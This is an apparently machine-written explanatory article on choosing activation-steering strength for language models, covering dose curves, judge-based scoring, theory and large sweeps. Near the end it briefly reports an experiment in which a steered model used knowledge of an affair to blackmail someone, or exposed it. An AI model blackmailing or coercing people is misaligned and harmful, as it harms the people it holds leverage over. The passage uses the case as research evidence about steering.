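# Adaptive dose-finding for activation steering strength

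## What steering strength is and what it means to calibrate it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates text, the operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. A multiplier called the steering strength sets the size of the addition. At low strength, the text barely changes. At high strength, it becomes incoherent, often repeating a single word. In between, a good vector changes the model's behavior while keeping the text readable.

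Finding that range is like finding the right dose of a new drug. Most researchers try a fixed list of strengths and keep the best one. Adaptive dose-finding replaces the list with a rule for choosing the next strength based on the results so far. Psychologists, statisticians and designers of clinical trials have worked on such rules for decades, because their measurements were also noisy and took a lot of resources to collect.

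### The vector and the update

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, has 32. At every layer each token has an activation, in that model a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds its own output to the list. Steering adds one more term at a layer the researcher picks. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

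*h* ← *h* + α*v*

where *h* is the activation, *v* the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model the opposite way.

*v* is usually computed as a difference of averages. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one matching the behavior and one matching its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged the differences. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share and ideally leaves only the behavior. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When they added it at layer 13, Llama 2 7B called a plan to eat only dessert a great idea with α = 2 and warned about sugar and fat with α = −2. Human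 readers and GPT-4 both rated the text as worse at larger multipliers, so the team capped the range.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has a direction in activation space, so a researcher who finds a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, can use its direction as *v*. The update is the same, and the researcher still has to choose α.

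### How a judge scores the result

Reading thousands of steered outputs by hand is slow, so researchers use a second language model as a judge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has the judge give each output a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the target concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any one of them is zero. An ordinary answer that never mentions the concept gets zero, and so does fluent text about the concept that ignores the instruction. The combined score is therefore low when steering is very weak or very strong.

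*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labels outputs instead of scoring them. An output is under-steered if it lacks the concept, successful if it answers the prompt coherently and shows the concept, and over-steered if it no longer answers coherently. In the paper's example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the steering vector is for emojis. The under-steered output is a plain definition, the successful one is a definition with emojis, and the over-steered one is a string of emojis. At a given strength, the success rate is the share of successful outputs and the incoherence rate is the share of over-steered ones.

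To check these labels, Fan and colleagues had three people review 600 outputs and found agreement of 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Finer judgments of fluency are less reliable. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people to rate 296 outputs on the AxBench scale. The human raters gave 77% of the outputs the top score for fluency, while the judge gave 175 of the 296 only a 1. The correlation between the two was 0.19, though a high correlation was unlikely with so many human ratings at the top of the scale. For calibration, the difference in severity matters more than the correlation. A limit of "10% incoherent outputs" gives a lower strength under a strict judge than under a lenient one, so a calibrated strength is specific to the judge used to set it.

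### Why raw strengths do not compare

α means little by itself, because the effect of steering also depends on the length of *v* and the size of the activation it is added to. Fan and colleagues built vectors by difference of means and by training a linear classifier. On two of their three models, the classifier vectors needed an α about 20 times larger than the difference-of-means vectors did for a similar effect. On the third model, the classifier vectors needed an α more than 20 times smaller than they did on the other two.

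Activation size also varies by layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that activations in GPT2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A vector half as long as the typical activation at layer 5 is only a tenth as long as the typical activation at layer 41. The model rescales activations to a standard size before each block of computation, so the effect of an added vector depends largely on its length relative to the activation.

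Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of increasing size with raw vectors and a fixed coefficient. The effect grew steadily with model size, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. But the raw vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of activation size, with no consistent relation to model size, so each model had received a different dose. Once they set the dose as a fraction of activation size and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend. The units were not the only problem, since correcting either the choice of metric or the fixed layer and strength also removed the trend.

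The remedy is relative strength:

relative strength = |α| × (length of *v*) ÷ (typical length of *h* at that layer)

If activations at a layer have a typical length of 100 and *v* has length 5, then α = 6 gives a relative strength of 0.3. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computes this ratio using the mean length of unsteered activations. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the median instead, which differed from the mean by about 1% at the relevant layers. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) uses the root mean square over the tokens of a prompt, and Xenos and colleagues scale the addition to each token's own activation. The marker that opens a text has an activation of very unusual size, which can distort any average, so Heimersheim and Turner leave it out.

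Strength can also be measured in units of the vector's natural length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), an experiment on a model that reads both images and text, defines one unit as the average difference between the model's activations for frightening scenes and for neutral ones. Those differences had lengths of 33 to 59, while the activations had lengths of 244 to 391. One natural unit was therefore a relative strength of about one seventh, and a relative strength of 1, which adds a vector as long as the activation itself, would have been about seven times as long as those differences. Either unit can be converted into the other once both lengths are measured, but the natural unit makes it easier to see how far a relative strength of 1 is outside the model's normal range.

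Using relative strength narrows the search for a good value, but the best value still varies. Xenos and colleagues tried relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and for difference-of-means vectors in Llama 3.1 8B the best value ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the concept. Some of that spread is probably noise, since a vector that barely works has no clear best strength. With their own, more effective vectors, the best value for most concepts was between 0.5 and 0.9, which is still a wide range for a dose. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled each coefficient by activation size, so the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times more strongly at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model than at layer 22. Coherence collapsed at layer 24, so this scaling did not make even two nearby layers equivalent. Raj likewise concludes that reporting the relative dose does not remove the need to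 choose it for each model.

### Two targets

"Calibrating" a steering vector can mean two different things, which the example below illustrates with invented numbers. The under-steered share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

| Relative strength | Under-steered | Successful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
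| 0.4 | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 8% | 90% |

A threshold target is the strength at which a steadily rising curve crosses a chosen level. If the limit is 10% incoherence, as in one published safety evaluation, the threshold target here is 0.3. A peak target is the strength with the highest success rate, which here is 0.4. Someone who wants as many successes as possible and can throw away the broken outputs should prefer 0.4, but 0.3 is the better choice if nearly every output needs to be readable.

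The two targets call for different searches. On a rising curve, a single measured rate is enough to tell whether to raise or lower the strength. If 30% of the outputs are incoherent and the limit is 10%, the strength is too high. A single success rate is not enough, because the success curve passes through a value such as 30% twice, between 0.2 and 0.3 on the way up and at 0.5 on the way down. The searcher has to compare at least two strengths or check why outputs failed. Nearly all the failures are under-steered at 0.2 and incoherent at 0.5, so labeling each output as under-steered, successful or incoherent shows which way to adjust the strength.

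Peaks also take more data to locate, because a curve is flat near its top. The incoherence rates at strengths 0.3 and 0.4 are 10% and 30%, and about 30 outputs at each strength make that gap as large as two standard errors. The success rates are 50% and 55%, and separating them equally well takes about 800 outputs at each strength. Choosing the wrong one of the two lowers the success rate by only five percentage points, so a search for the peak can reasonably stop once it is close.

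Many published procedures combine the two targets. Raj picks the strength that changes behavior most while keeping the drop in score on three standard ability tests within a limit. The result can depend heavily on that limit. A limit of one percentage point left 32 of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction with no steering, while a limit of five points left none without it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* similarly restricts the choice to coefficients that keep the share of invalid outputs under a cap. In the invented example, the best success rate within a 10% incoherence limit is at 0.3, so the mixed rule and the pure threshold agree. They agree whenever success is still rising at the point where the limit takes effect.

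This assumes that real dose curves have roughly these shapes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified model that most token probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. Fan and colleagues measured success rates that rose and then fell in all three models they tested.

### What a grid costs and what adaptive search changes

With a fixed grid, the experimenter chooses every test in advance. The number of outputs is strengths × layers × prompts × samples per prompt, and each output needs at least one call to the judge. For a single vector, six strengths, one layer, 50 prompts and one sample per prompt make 300 outputs. Testing nine layers raises that to 2,700, and taking four samples per prompt raises it to 10,800. Fan and colleagues crossed 150 concepts with 50 prompts on three models, using 45 strengths for one kind of vector and 18 for the other, which required generating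 and labeling 1.42 million outputs.

Researchers reduce computation by testing fewer prompts, layers or strengths. Wu, Arora and colleagues limited the prompts. For each concept they drew ten instructions, chose the best strength on five of them and tested it on the other five. Over 500 concepts the errors average out well enough to compare steering methods, but five outputs per strength are far too few to find the best strength reliably for any single concept. Raj limited the layers and strengths instead, scanning every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, then testing a grid of nine strengths on the nine layers around the best one. This is a small step toward adaptive search, since the scan's result determines which layers are tested in the grid.

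A fully adaptive search takes that step after every output or small batch. In the invented example, a grid of 300 outputs includes 50 at 0.6, where nine in ten are incoherent and the first few would have been enough to reject that strength. An adaptive rule stops testing 0.6 after those few and generates the rest near 0.3 or 0.4, where the decision is hard. The simplest such rule, which Fan and colleagues include as a baseline, tries strengths in ascending order on a given prompt and stops at the first success.

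*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses "adaptive steering strength" to mean a strength that changes from prompt to prompt while the model is in use, and is weaker where the activation already points the desired way. In adaptive dose-finding, the sequence of tests adapts instead, and the search may well end in one fixed strength for every prompt. Such a search provides less information about the rest of the curve than a grid does. After 300 outputs, a grid gives a rough estimate at all six strengths, so a researcher who later changes the incoherence limit from 10% to 30% can find the new answer in the existing data. An adaptive search that settled around 0.3 provides little information about 0.4.

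## What theory predicts about the dose curve

A threshold search relies on a dose curve that only rises, and a peak search relies on one with a single peak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shapes of several dose curves from a model of text simple enough to solve exactly, then compared them with measurements on eleven language models.

### The simplified model

In the simplified model, the vocabulary splits into non-overlapping groups of equal size, and each group is one concept. The paper's example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three uppercase letters and three Greek letters. A context is a string of tokens from a single group, such as *aab*. The next token can come from any group, but its probabilities depend only on the context's group, and each token is most likely after a context from its own group.

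The network gives each context its own activation *h*, which training can set to any value, and a matrix turns *h* into one score per token. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so that these probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. This is realistic for such a small problem, because the network they trained reached a loss of 1.3318, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317. The steering vector is a difference of means, as in most real experiments.

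The theory leaves out most of a language model, including attention, the stack of layers and the normalization between them. Real contexts mix concepts, and a concept like dishonesty has no fixed list of words. The theory also covers only a single next token, whereas a judge reads a whole answer, in which each steered token becomes part of the context for the next.

In exchange, the effect of steering has an exact formula. For each token *z*, let *M*(*z*) be its average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability in the contexts that do not. If *p*(*z*) is the token's probability without steering, its probability at strength α is

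*p*(*z*) · e^(α*M*(*z*)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Each unit of α therefore multiplies a token's weight by a fixed factor, e^*M*, and the division brings the total back to 1. *M* is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### Why a word's probability rises and then falls

Here is an example with invented numbers and only three words. Suppose a vector for joy comes from one neutral context and one joyful context. After the neutral context, the next word is "weather" with probability 90%, "happy" with 9% and "ecstatic" with 1%. After the joyful context, the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%. One unit of α then multiplies the weight of "weather" by 20/90, or about 0.22, that of "happy" by about 6.7 and that of "ecstatic" by 20. Steering the neutral context gives these probabilities:

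| α | "weather" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60.5% | 33.1% | 6.4% | 39.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.7% | 61.0% | 35.2% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 99.4% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 25% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At α = 1, steering turns the neutral prediction into exactly the joyful one. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference beyond anything in either context. "Happy" first gains probability from "weather". Once "weather" is nearly gone, the only other word left is "ecstatic", whose weight grows three times as much per unit of α. "Happy" therefore peaks at about 63% near α = 1.25 and then declines.

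The same thing happens with any number of tokens. A token's probability rises as long as its *M* is above the current probability-weighted average of *M*. Steering keeps raising that average by shifting probability toward tokens with high *M*, so the average passes each token's *M* exactly once. Every token's probability therefore has a single peak, except that the tokens with the highest *M* rise forever and those with the lowest *M* only fall (Theorem 3.3). Tokens outside the target concept have lower *M*, so they peak earlier. In the example, a fourth word with *M* just below zero would rise a little and peak before "happy" does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this explains the working range. At moderate strengths, unrelated tokens are already losing probability, but probability is not yet concentrated on one or two words.

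### The concept as a whole, the loss and the far end

The total probability of the joy words always increases with α. Theorem 3.6 proves this for any target concept and gives the curve's form, an S-shaped tanh function with a stretched α axis. The probability increases because the concept's log-odds do. These are the logarithm of the ratio between the concept's probability and the probability of everything else. They rise at a rate equal to the average *M* inside the concept minus the average *M* outside it, which is always positive. If this rate were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. In the example the rate stays between 3.5 and 4.5, so the curve is nearly logistic.

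Other concepts lose out. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest *M*, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this in words as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give zero.)

A high concept probability can hide a broken output. At α = 4 the joy words have almost all the probability, but nine words in ten would be "ecstatic". A quality measure has to catch this, and the one in the theory is cross-entropy loss: the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token of ordinary text. By Theorem 3.8, the loss near α = 0 rises by

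½ × (average variance of *M*) × α²

The loss has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, where the curve is flat. Small doses therefore add little loss. In the example's neutral context, α = 0.1 adds 0.006 to the loss and α = 0.2 adds 0.027, more than four times as much. The probability of a joy word rises from 10% to 13.6% at α = 0.1 and 18.4% at α = 0.2, so doubling the dose only slightly more than doubles the benefit.

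The simplified model fails at very large α, where it predicts that the loss keeps rising almost linearly. Proposition 4.1 covers this region for a real transformer. After steering, the final activation is the original *h*, plus α*v*, plus everything the later layers add. Because each later block rescales its input, what it adds stays bounded however large α becomes. The transformer also rescales the final sum before turning it into token scores, so at very large α the result depends only on the direction of *v*. The loss then levels off, and the transformer predicts the same next token for every prompt, which fits the repeated single words that researchers see in over-steered text.

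### Checks on eleven models

The 11 models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and the 12 concepts included joy, evil, math and sycophancy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to write 500 texts expressing each concept. To compute the difference, they compared these with either 500 texts about the opposite concept or 500 that the steered model had produced from an empty prompt.

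The results were cleanest for loss, which was U-shaped around zero and leveled off at large α in every model when measured on a million tokens of web text. The team also plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. Because the team picked these tokens for their probability at an extreme strength, the plots confirm the bump for words related to the concept but are weaker evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

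Concept probability was less regular. For each strength, the team sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B label whether the concept was present. Any related word counted, even in incoherent text, so these curves measure whether the concept appeared, not whether steering succeeded. Most curves were roughly S-shaped. They were erratic when steering at early layers, less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models, and less clean for a hard concept like lying than for joy. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated before concept words became the most likely.

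A lenient judge can make a rising curve look as if it turns back, which could send a search in the wrong direction. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from outputs with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly labeled as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of the early spike. The team wrote that prompt after seeing the dip, so the result does not prove that every dip is a labeling error.

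### Where the rise stops

Two other papers arrive at a similar curve in different ways, and both limit the range in which it keeps rising. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a constant shift in the log-odds of a concept, which also gives an S-shaped response. That shape appeared in its experiments on persona-matching behavior, but its main analysis covers only strengths at which the response moves in one direction.

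Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured what happens outside that range. They wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite, and computed how likely the steered model was to produce each, which requires no sampling or judge. The log-odds between the two answers rose linearly at small strengths, then flattened. The probability of producing either answer, their measure of general competence, was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

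Their explanation is that training teaches a model to handle only a limited region of activation space. Steering moves the activation along a straight line that eventually leaves this region, and the later layers process it less and less reliably. Their formula multiplies the steering effect by a factor for this loss of reliability, so the preference for the concept can shrink again at high strength. The formula fits the curves from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B well, explaining more than 95% of the variance in most settings. But it has up to nine adjustable numbers for each preference curve, enough to fit many smooth curves, so the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The flattening itself was measured directly.

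A search can treat the concept curve and the loss as rising until outputs degenerate, but the probability of a single word may fall sooner. Someone who scores outputs by counting the word "happy" could therefore mistake an overdose for an underdose. The success rate requires coherence as well as the concept, which would explain the rise and fall that Fan and colleagues measured.

### Strength as an angle and a length

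All of these accounts treat strength as one number. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, argue that it should be two, because adding α*v* to an activation both turns it toward *v* and changes its length, by amounts that vary across tokens even when α is the same. Earlier methods rotate activations instead of adding to them. *Angular Steering* rotates them within a fixed plane, and *Spherical Steering* rotates them toward a target direction while keeping their length.

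To find where a model stores a concept, Aparin and Gaintseva first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers that used only the activation's direction did about as well as those that used the whole activation. On one sentiment dataset with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.4% using direction alone, 92.5% using the whole activation, and 53.4%, close to guessing, using length alone.

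They then steered every token to a chosen cosine with *v*, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Let *r* be the length of the activation, *c* its cosine before steering and γ the target. If *v* has length 1, the α that reaches the target by addition is

α = *r* × (γ√(1 − *c*²) ÷ √(1 − γ²) − *c*)

The second and third columns below show this formula applied to an activation that starts perpendicular to *v*. The other columns are Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements for rotation. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is shown as a multiple of its unsteered value, and the task gain is in percentage points.

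| Target cosine | Relative strength needed | Length after addition | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task gain, original length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | × 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | × 1.05 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | × 1.15 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | × 1.40 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one point to the task gain and multiplied perplexity by almost five. At 0.7 the gain fell, so it still rises and then falls when angle replaces α as the measure of steering strength. Making the activation 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity at 0.7 and changed the task gain by less than two points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept, but they did not test this directly.

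Their evidence on length is mixed. When they used a single α for all tokens and then shrank each result back to its original length, quality barely changed. They also steered at only one depth per model and offer no rule for choosing the length. The angle is still useful as a unit of dose because it accounts for each token's activation size and starting direction. Matching α to an average angle also takes little compute. Aparin and Gaintseva did it by binary search on stored activations, without generating any text, though someone still has to choose the angle.

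### Why the best strength moves with the prompt

The softmax formula multiplies the probabilities the prompt starts with, so the α at which a word peaks depends on the prompt. In the three-word example, "happy" peaks near α = 1.25. With the same vector but starting probabilities of 50% for "weather", 45% for "happy" and 5% for "ecstatic", it peaks near α = 0.76. The α needed to reach a given threshold also varies. Joy words reach 50% at an α of about 0.62 with the first prompt, while with the second they start at 50%.

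*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in real models. The study steered models' representations of time horizons and fitted a logistic curve to each response. Explicit anchoring in the prompt made the switch sharper and moved it to a lower strength, although the response reached nearly 100% with or without anchoring. Uneven activation lengths add to the variation, because one α gives different tokens different relative doses. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the lengths of activations for generated tokens typically varied by 11% to 21% around their mean in six instruction-tuned models, and by 90% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

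*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this variation is unpredictable. For each prompt there is an ideal direction, from the current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many examples is only partly aligned with that direction, and its remaining component mixes in other concepts, which can help or hinder the target. Gao, Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that knowing the ideal direction is enough to determine the size of this component but not whether it helps. The proof covers only what can be inferred from geometry, so it doesn't rule out finding out by generating some text and looking at it.

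A search for one fixed strength uses the dose curve averaged over prompts. If the individual curves rise, their average also rises, but more gradually, so a threshold search remains valid. If they are peaked, their average can be broad or have two peaks, which makes a peak search harder. In both cases, the strength found depends on the mix of prompts tested, and thresholds can also shift between chat and agent settings.

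### The two-step rule

Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a practical rule from their results, though they did not test it. The first step is to find the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates and search only below it. When a model degenerates, a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. Comparing next-token predictions across a handful of unrelated prompts would reveal both signs without generating full answers. The second step is to choose the strength in that range that gives the most concept presence while keeping the rise in loss under a set limit.

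If the theory holds, concept presence is still rising when the loss reaches its limit, so this mixed rule reduces to a threshold target. The loss on a fixed text has no sampling noise, so ordinary bisection can find where it crosses the limit. Each step tests the middle of the range and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Eight tests shrink the range by a factor of 256 without a judge.

Using loss as the quality limit is the weak point. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward and away from personality traits and found that perplexity did not fully track the decline in coherence of generated text. A standard test of instruction-following also missed the early stages of the decline. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering induced an extreme persona than when it pushed toward neutral behavior, so a loss limit that is safe in one direction may be too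 loose in the other. Loss can rule out the highest strengths with little compute, but setting the final dose still requires generating and judging text at the remaining strengths.

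## What large sweeps of steering strength have measured

Fan and colleagues measured the dose curve by generating and judging text at every strength on a long grid. Their 1.42 million outputs, from 150 concepts and 50 prompts, make up a dataset called ASTEER. They used three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means vector and a classifier vector from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without. Each of the six combinations of model and vector type took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs.

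GPT-5-nano was the only judge. Its agreement with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had a kappa of 0.74, below the 0.83 for human reviewers. If GPT-5-nano labels too much odd text as coherent, incoherence starts rising at lower strengths than the measured curves show. Fan and colleagues dropped every pair of prompt and concept where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper, so the remaining successes required a change from the unsteered answer.

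### The inverted U

In all six combinations, the under-steered share fell steadily as α increased and the over-steered share rose steadily. The success rate rose and then fell, in an inverted U. This supports both kinds of search, since the incoherence rate can serve for a threshold target and the success rate has a peak to find. But success was rare:

| Model | Vector type | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
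|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Classifier | 10.7% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 23.2% | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Classifier | 18.4% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

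These percentages appear to average over the whole grid, including strengths that are far too low or far too high, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength. Success also stayed low at every strength when Fan and colleagues plotted all concepts together. That can happen even if each concept steers well at its own best strength. For example, if ten concepts each succeed 60% of the time, but only in ranges of α that do not overlap, the combined success rate never exceeds 6%.

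Low-level concepts are formats, such as emojis or uppercase. Mid-level concepts are things like a warning or a clarifying question, and high-level concepts are topics and personas. Low-level concepts did worst in every row. Fan and colleagues suggest that a single direction captures surface features less well than meaning. The choice of concepts may also contribute, because the list includes requirements like "exactly 3 bullet points", and steering by a constant amount at every token seems poorly suited to meeting them.

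Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different ranking. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait. Format cues and personas such as pirates reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and began to decline at smaller coefficients. In the paper's comparison of steering with prompting, however, personality traits average 90.8 out of 100 and personas 67.1. Neither paper gives a dependable rule for predicting the dose from the type of behavior.

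The two sweeps agree better on the shape of the curves. In Bas and Novak's data, coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, while the trait score for most behaviors rose and then fell. The simplified theory predicts instead that the total probability of a concept's words keeps rising. GPT-4.1, the judge, may have given broken text low trait scores even when the trait was present. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found a similar decline with automatic topic scores, which rose up to a strength of 2 and dropped at 5, where the text degraded. A low concept score can therefore result from steering too strongly.

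Bas and Novak also looked for a way to avoid the sweep by checking whether the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples predicted how well it steered. They found essentially no correlation (−0.045). They tested average performance, which leaves open whether some other property of the vector predicts its best strength. They also found that the best strength depends on how much data went into the vector. In their plot for a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Rebuilding a vector with more data will therefore probably require recalibrating it.

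### Concepts with no working range

The width of the working range varied as much as its location. In ASTEER, outputs for some concepts shifted gradually from under-steered to successful to over-steered as α increased. Others jumped from no effect to collapse within a small range of α, with almost no successes in between. Prompts also changed how outputs responded to α, but less than concepts did. The roughly 20-fold gaps in α between vector types and between models partly reflect differences in units, but rescaling α cannot fix a missing working range.

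Braun and colleagues steered 13 models while the models summarized dialogues, news and scientific papers, usually with 250 documents per setting. With a sentiment vector, the tone of Llama 8B's summaries shifted steadily with strength, and their match to reference summaries held up between −1.5 and 1.5. With a toxicity vector, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1, but toxic language appeared only at 2 or more, so no strength produced fluent toxic text. They attribute this to safety training, which the vector overcame only by pushing the activations far outside their normal range.

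Changing the prompt can give steering a usable range of strengths that the vector alone lacks. Adding a request for toxicity to the prompt made Llama 3B produce much more of it at moderate strengths. A matching prompt also reduced the strength needed to shift Gemma 12B's average sentiment score by about 0.5, from about 1.5 with steering alone to 0.5.

As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts in their summaries that fitted the steering, such as good news that was not in the article, and then began repeating words. A judge that checks only fluency would miss the invented facts. For tasks where accuracy matters, the highest usable strength is therefore below the point where text becomes incoherent.

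### Three curve shapes in one larger model

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The model worked as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Yap made vectors for five traits and ran 50 scenarios with each vector at each strength.

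Steering produced three kinds of curve, depending on the trait. Autonomy and deference gave an inverted U. Persistence and risk calibration showed only suppression, meaning that the model asked the user fewer questions but did nothing else instead at any strength. Tool-use eagerness got worse at middle strengths and changed into a new behavior at higher strengths. The table compares tool-use eagerness with autonomy and counts any tool call other than a question to the user as a proactive call.

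| α | Autonomy: proactive calls per scenario | Autonomy: scenarios with no tool call | Tool use: proactive calls per scenario | Tool use: scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – |

At α = 3, the tool-use vector made the model search the web constantly, with searches making up 88% of its calls. Yap calls this a phase transition. An ordinary threshold search would miss it. If the limit were set at 50% of scenarios having no tool call, a threshold search starting at α = 2 would find 58%, move to lower strengths, and never reach the strength where the share falls to 26%.

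The evidence for this shape is limited. "Worse" refers only to the share of scenarios with no tool call, which Yap uses as a sign of incoherence even though the unsteered model makes no call in 38% of scenarios. The average number of proactive calls rose throughout. The increase from 38% to 58% is a change from 19 scenarios to 29, or about two standard errors, and one or two gaps of that size would be expected by chance among 35 steered conditions. In a second set of runs, which steered only while the model read the prompt, the shares were 60%, 84% and 76% at the same three strengths. These runs make the worsening more believable, but they show no clear recovery at α = 3.

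The average of four calls is also misleading. Yap reports an effect size of 0.39, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If Yap used the standard formula, a difference of 3.7 calls implies that the counts at α = 3 had a standard deviation of about 13, so at least one scenario must have included dozens of calls. Some of the "new behavior" is probably a few runs stuck in a search loop, although 37 of the 50 scenarios contained at least one call.

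The study's tool-use and risk-calibration vectors were unusually well matched. They acted at the same layer, had lengths of 23.8 and 22.5, and came from classifiers that predicted their traits about equally well on held-out examples. But one redirected the model's behavior and the other only suppressed it. Since nearly equal relative strengths produced differently shaped curves, researchers can use relative strength to choose where to begin a search but not to predict what they will find.

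### One vector with several behaviors

Stronger steering can also change which behavior a model produces. The Decoder, a news site, described an Anthropic experiment in which a model could use its knowledge of an affair for blackmail. Moderate steering toward anger made blackmail more common. At high strength, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage. A plot of blackmail alone would turn down at that point, even though the output was still coherent and arguably angrier.

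In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) deliberately constructed an extreme case. He used gradient descent to learn one vector that steers a language model toward a single, different task at each of four strengths. He also learned two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one. He uses these results to challenge the idea that a vector's direction in activation space represents one concept and its length represents the concept's intensity.

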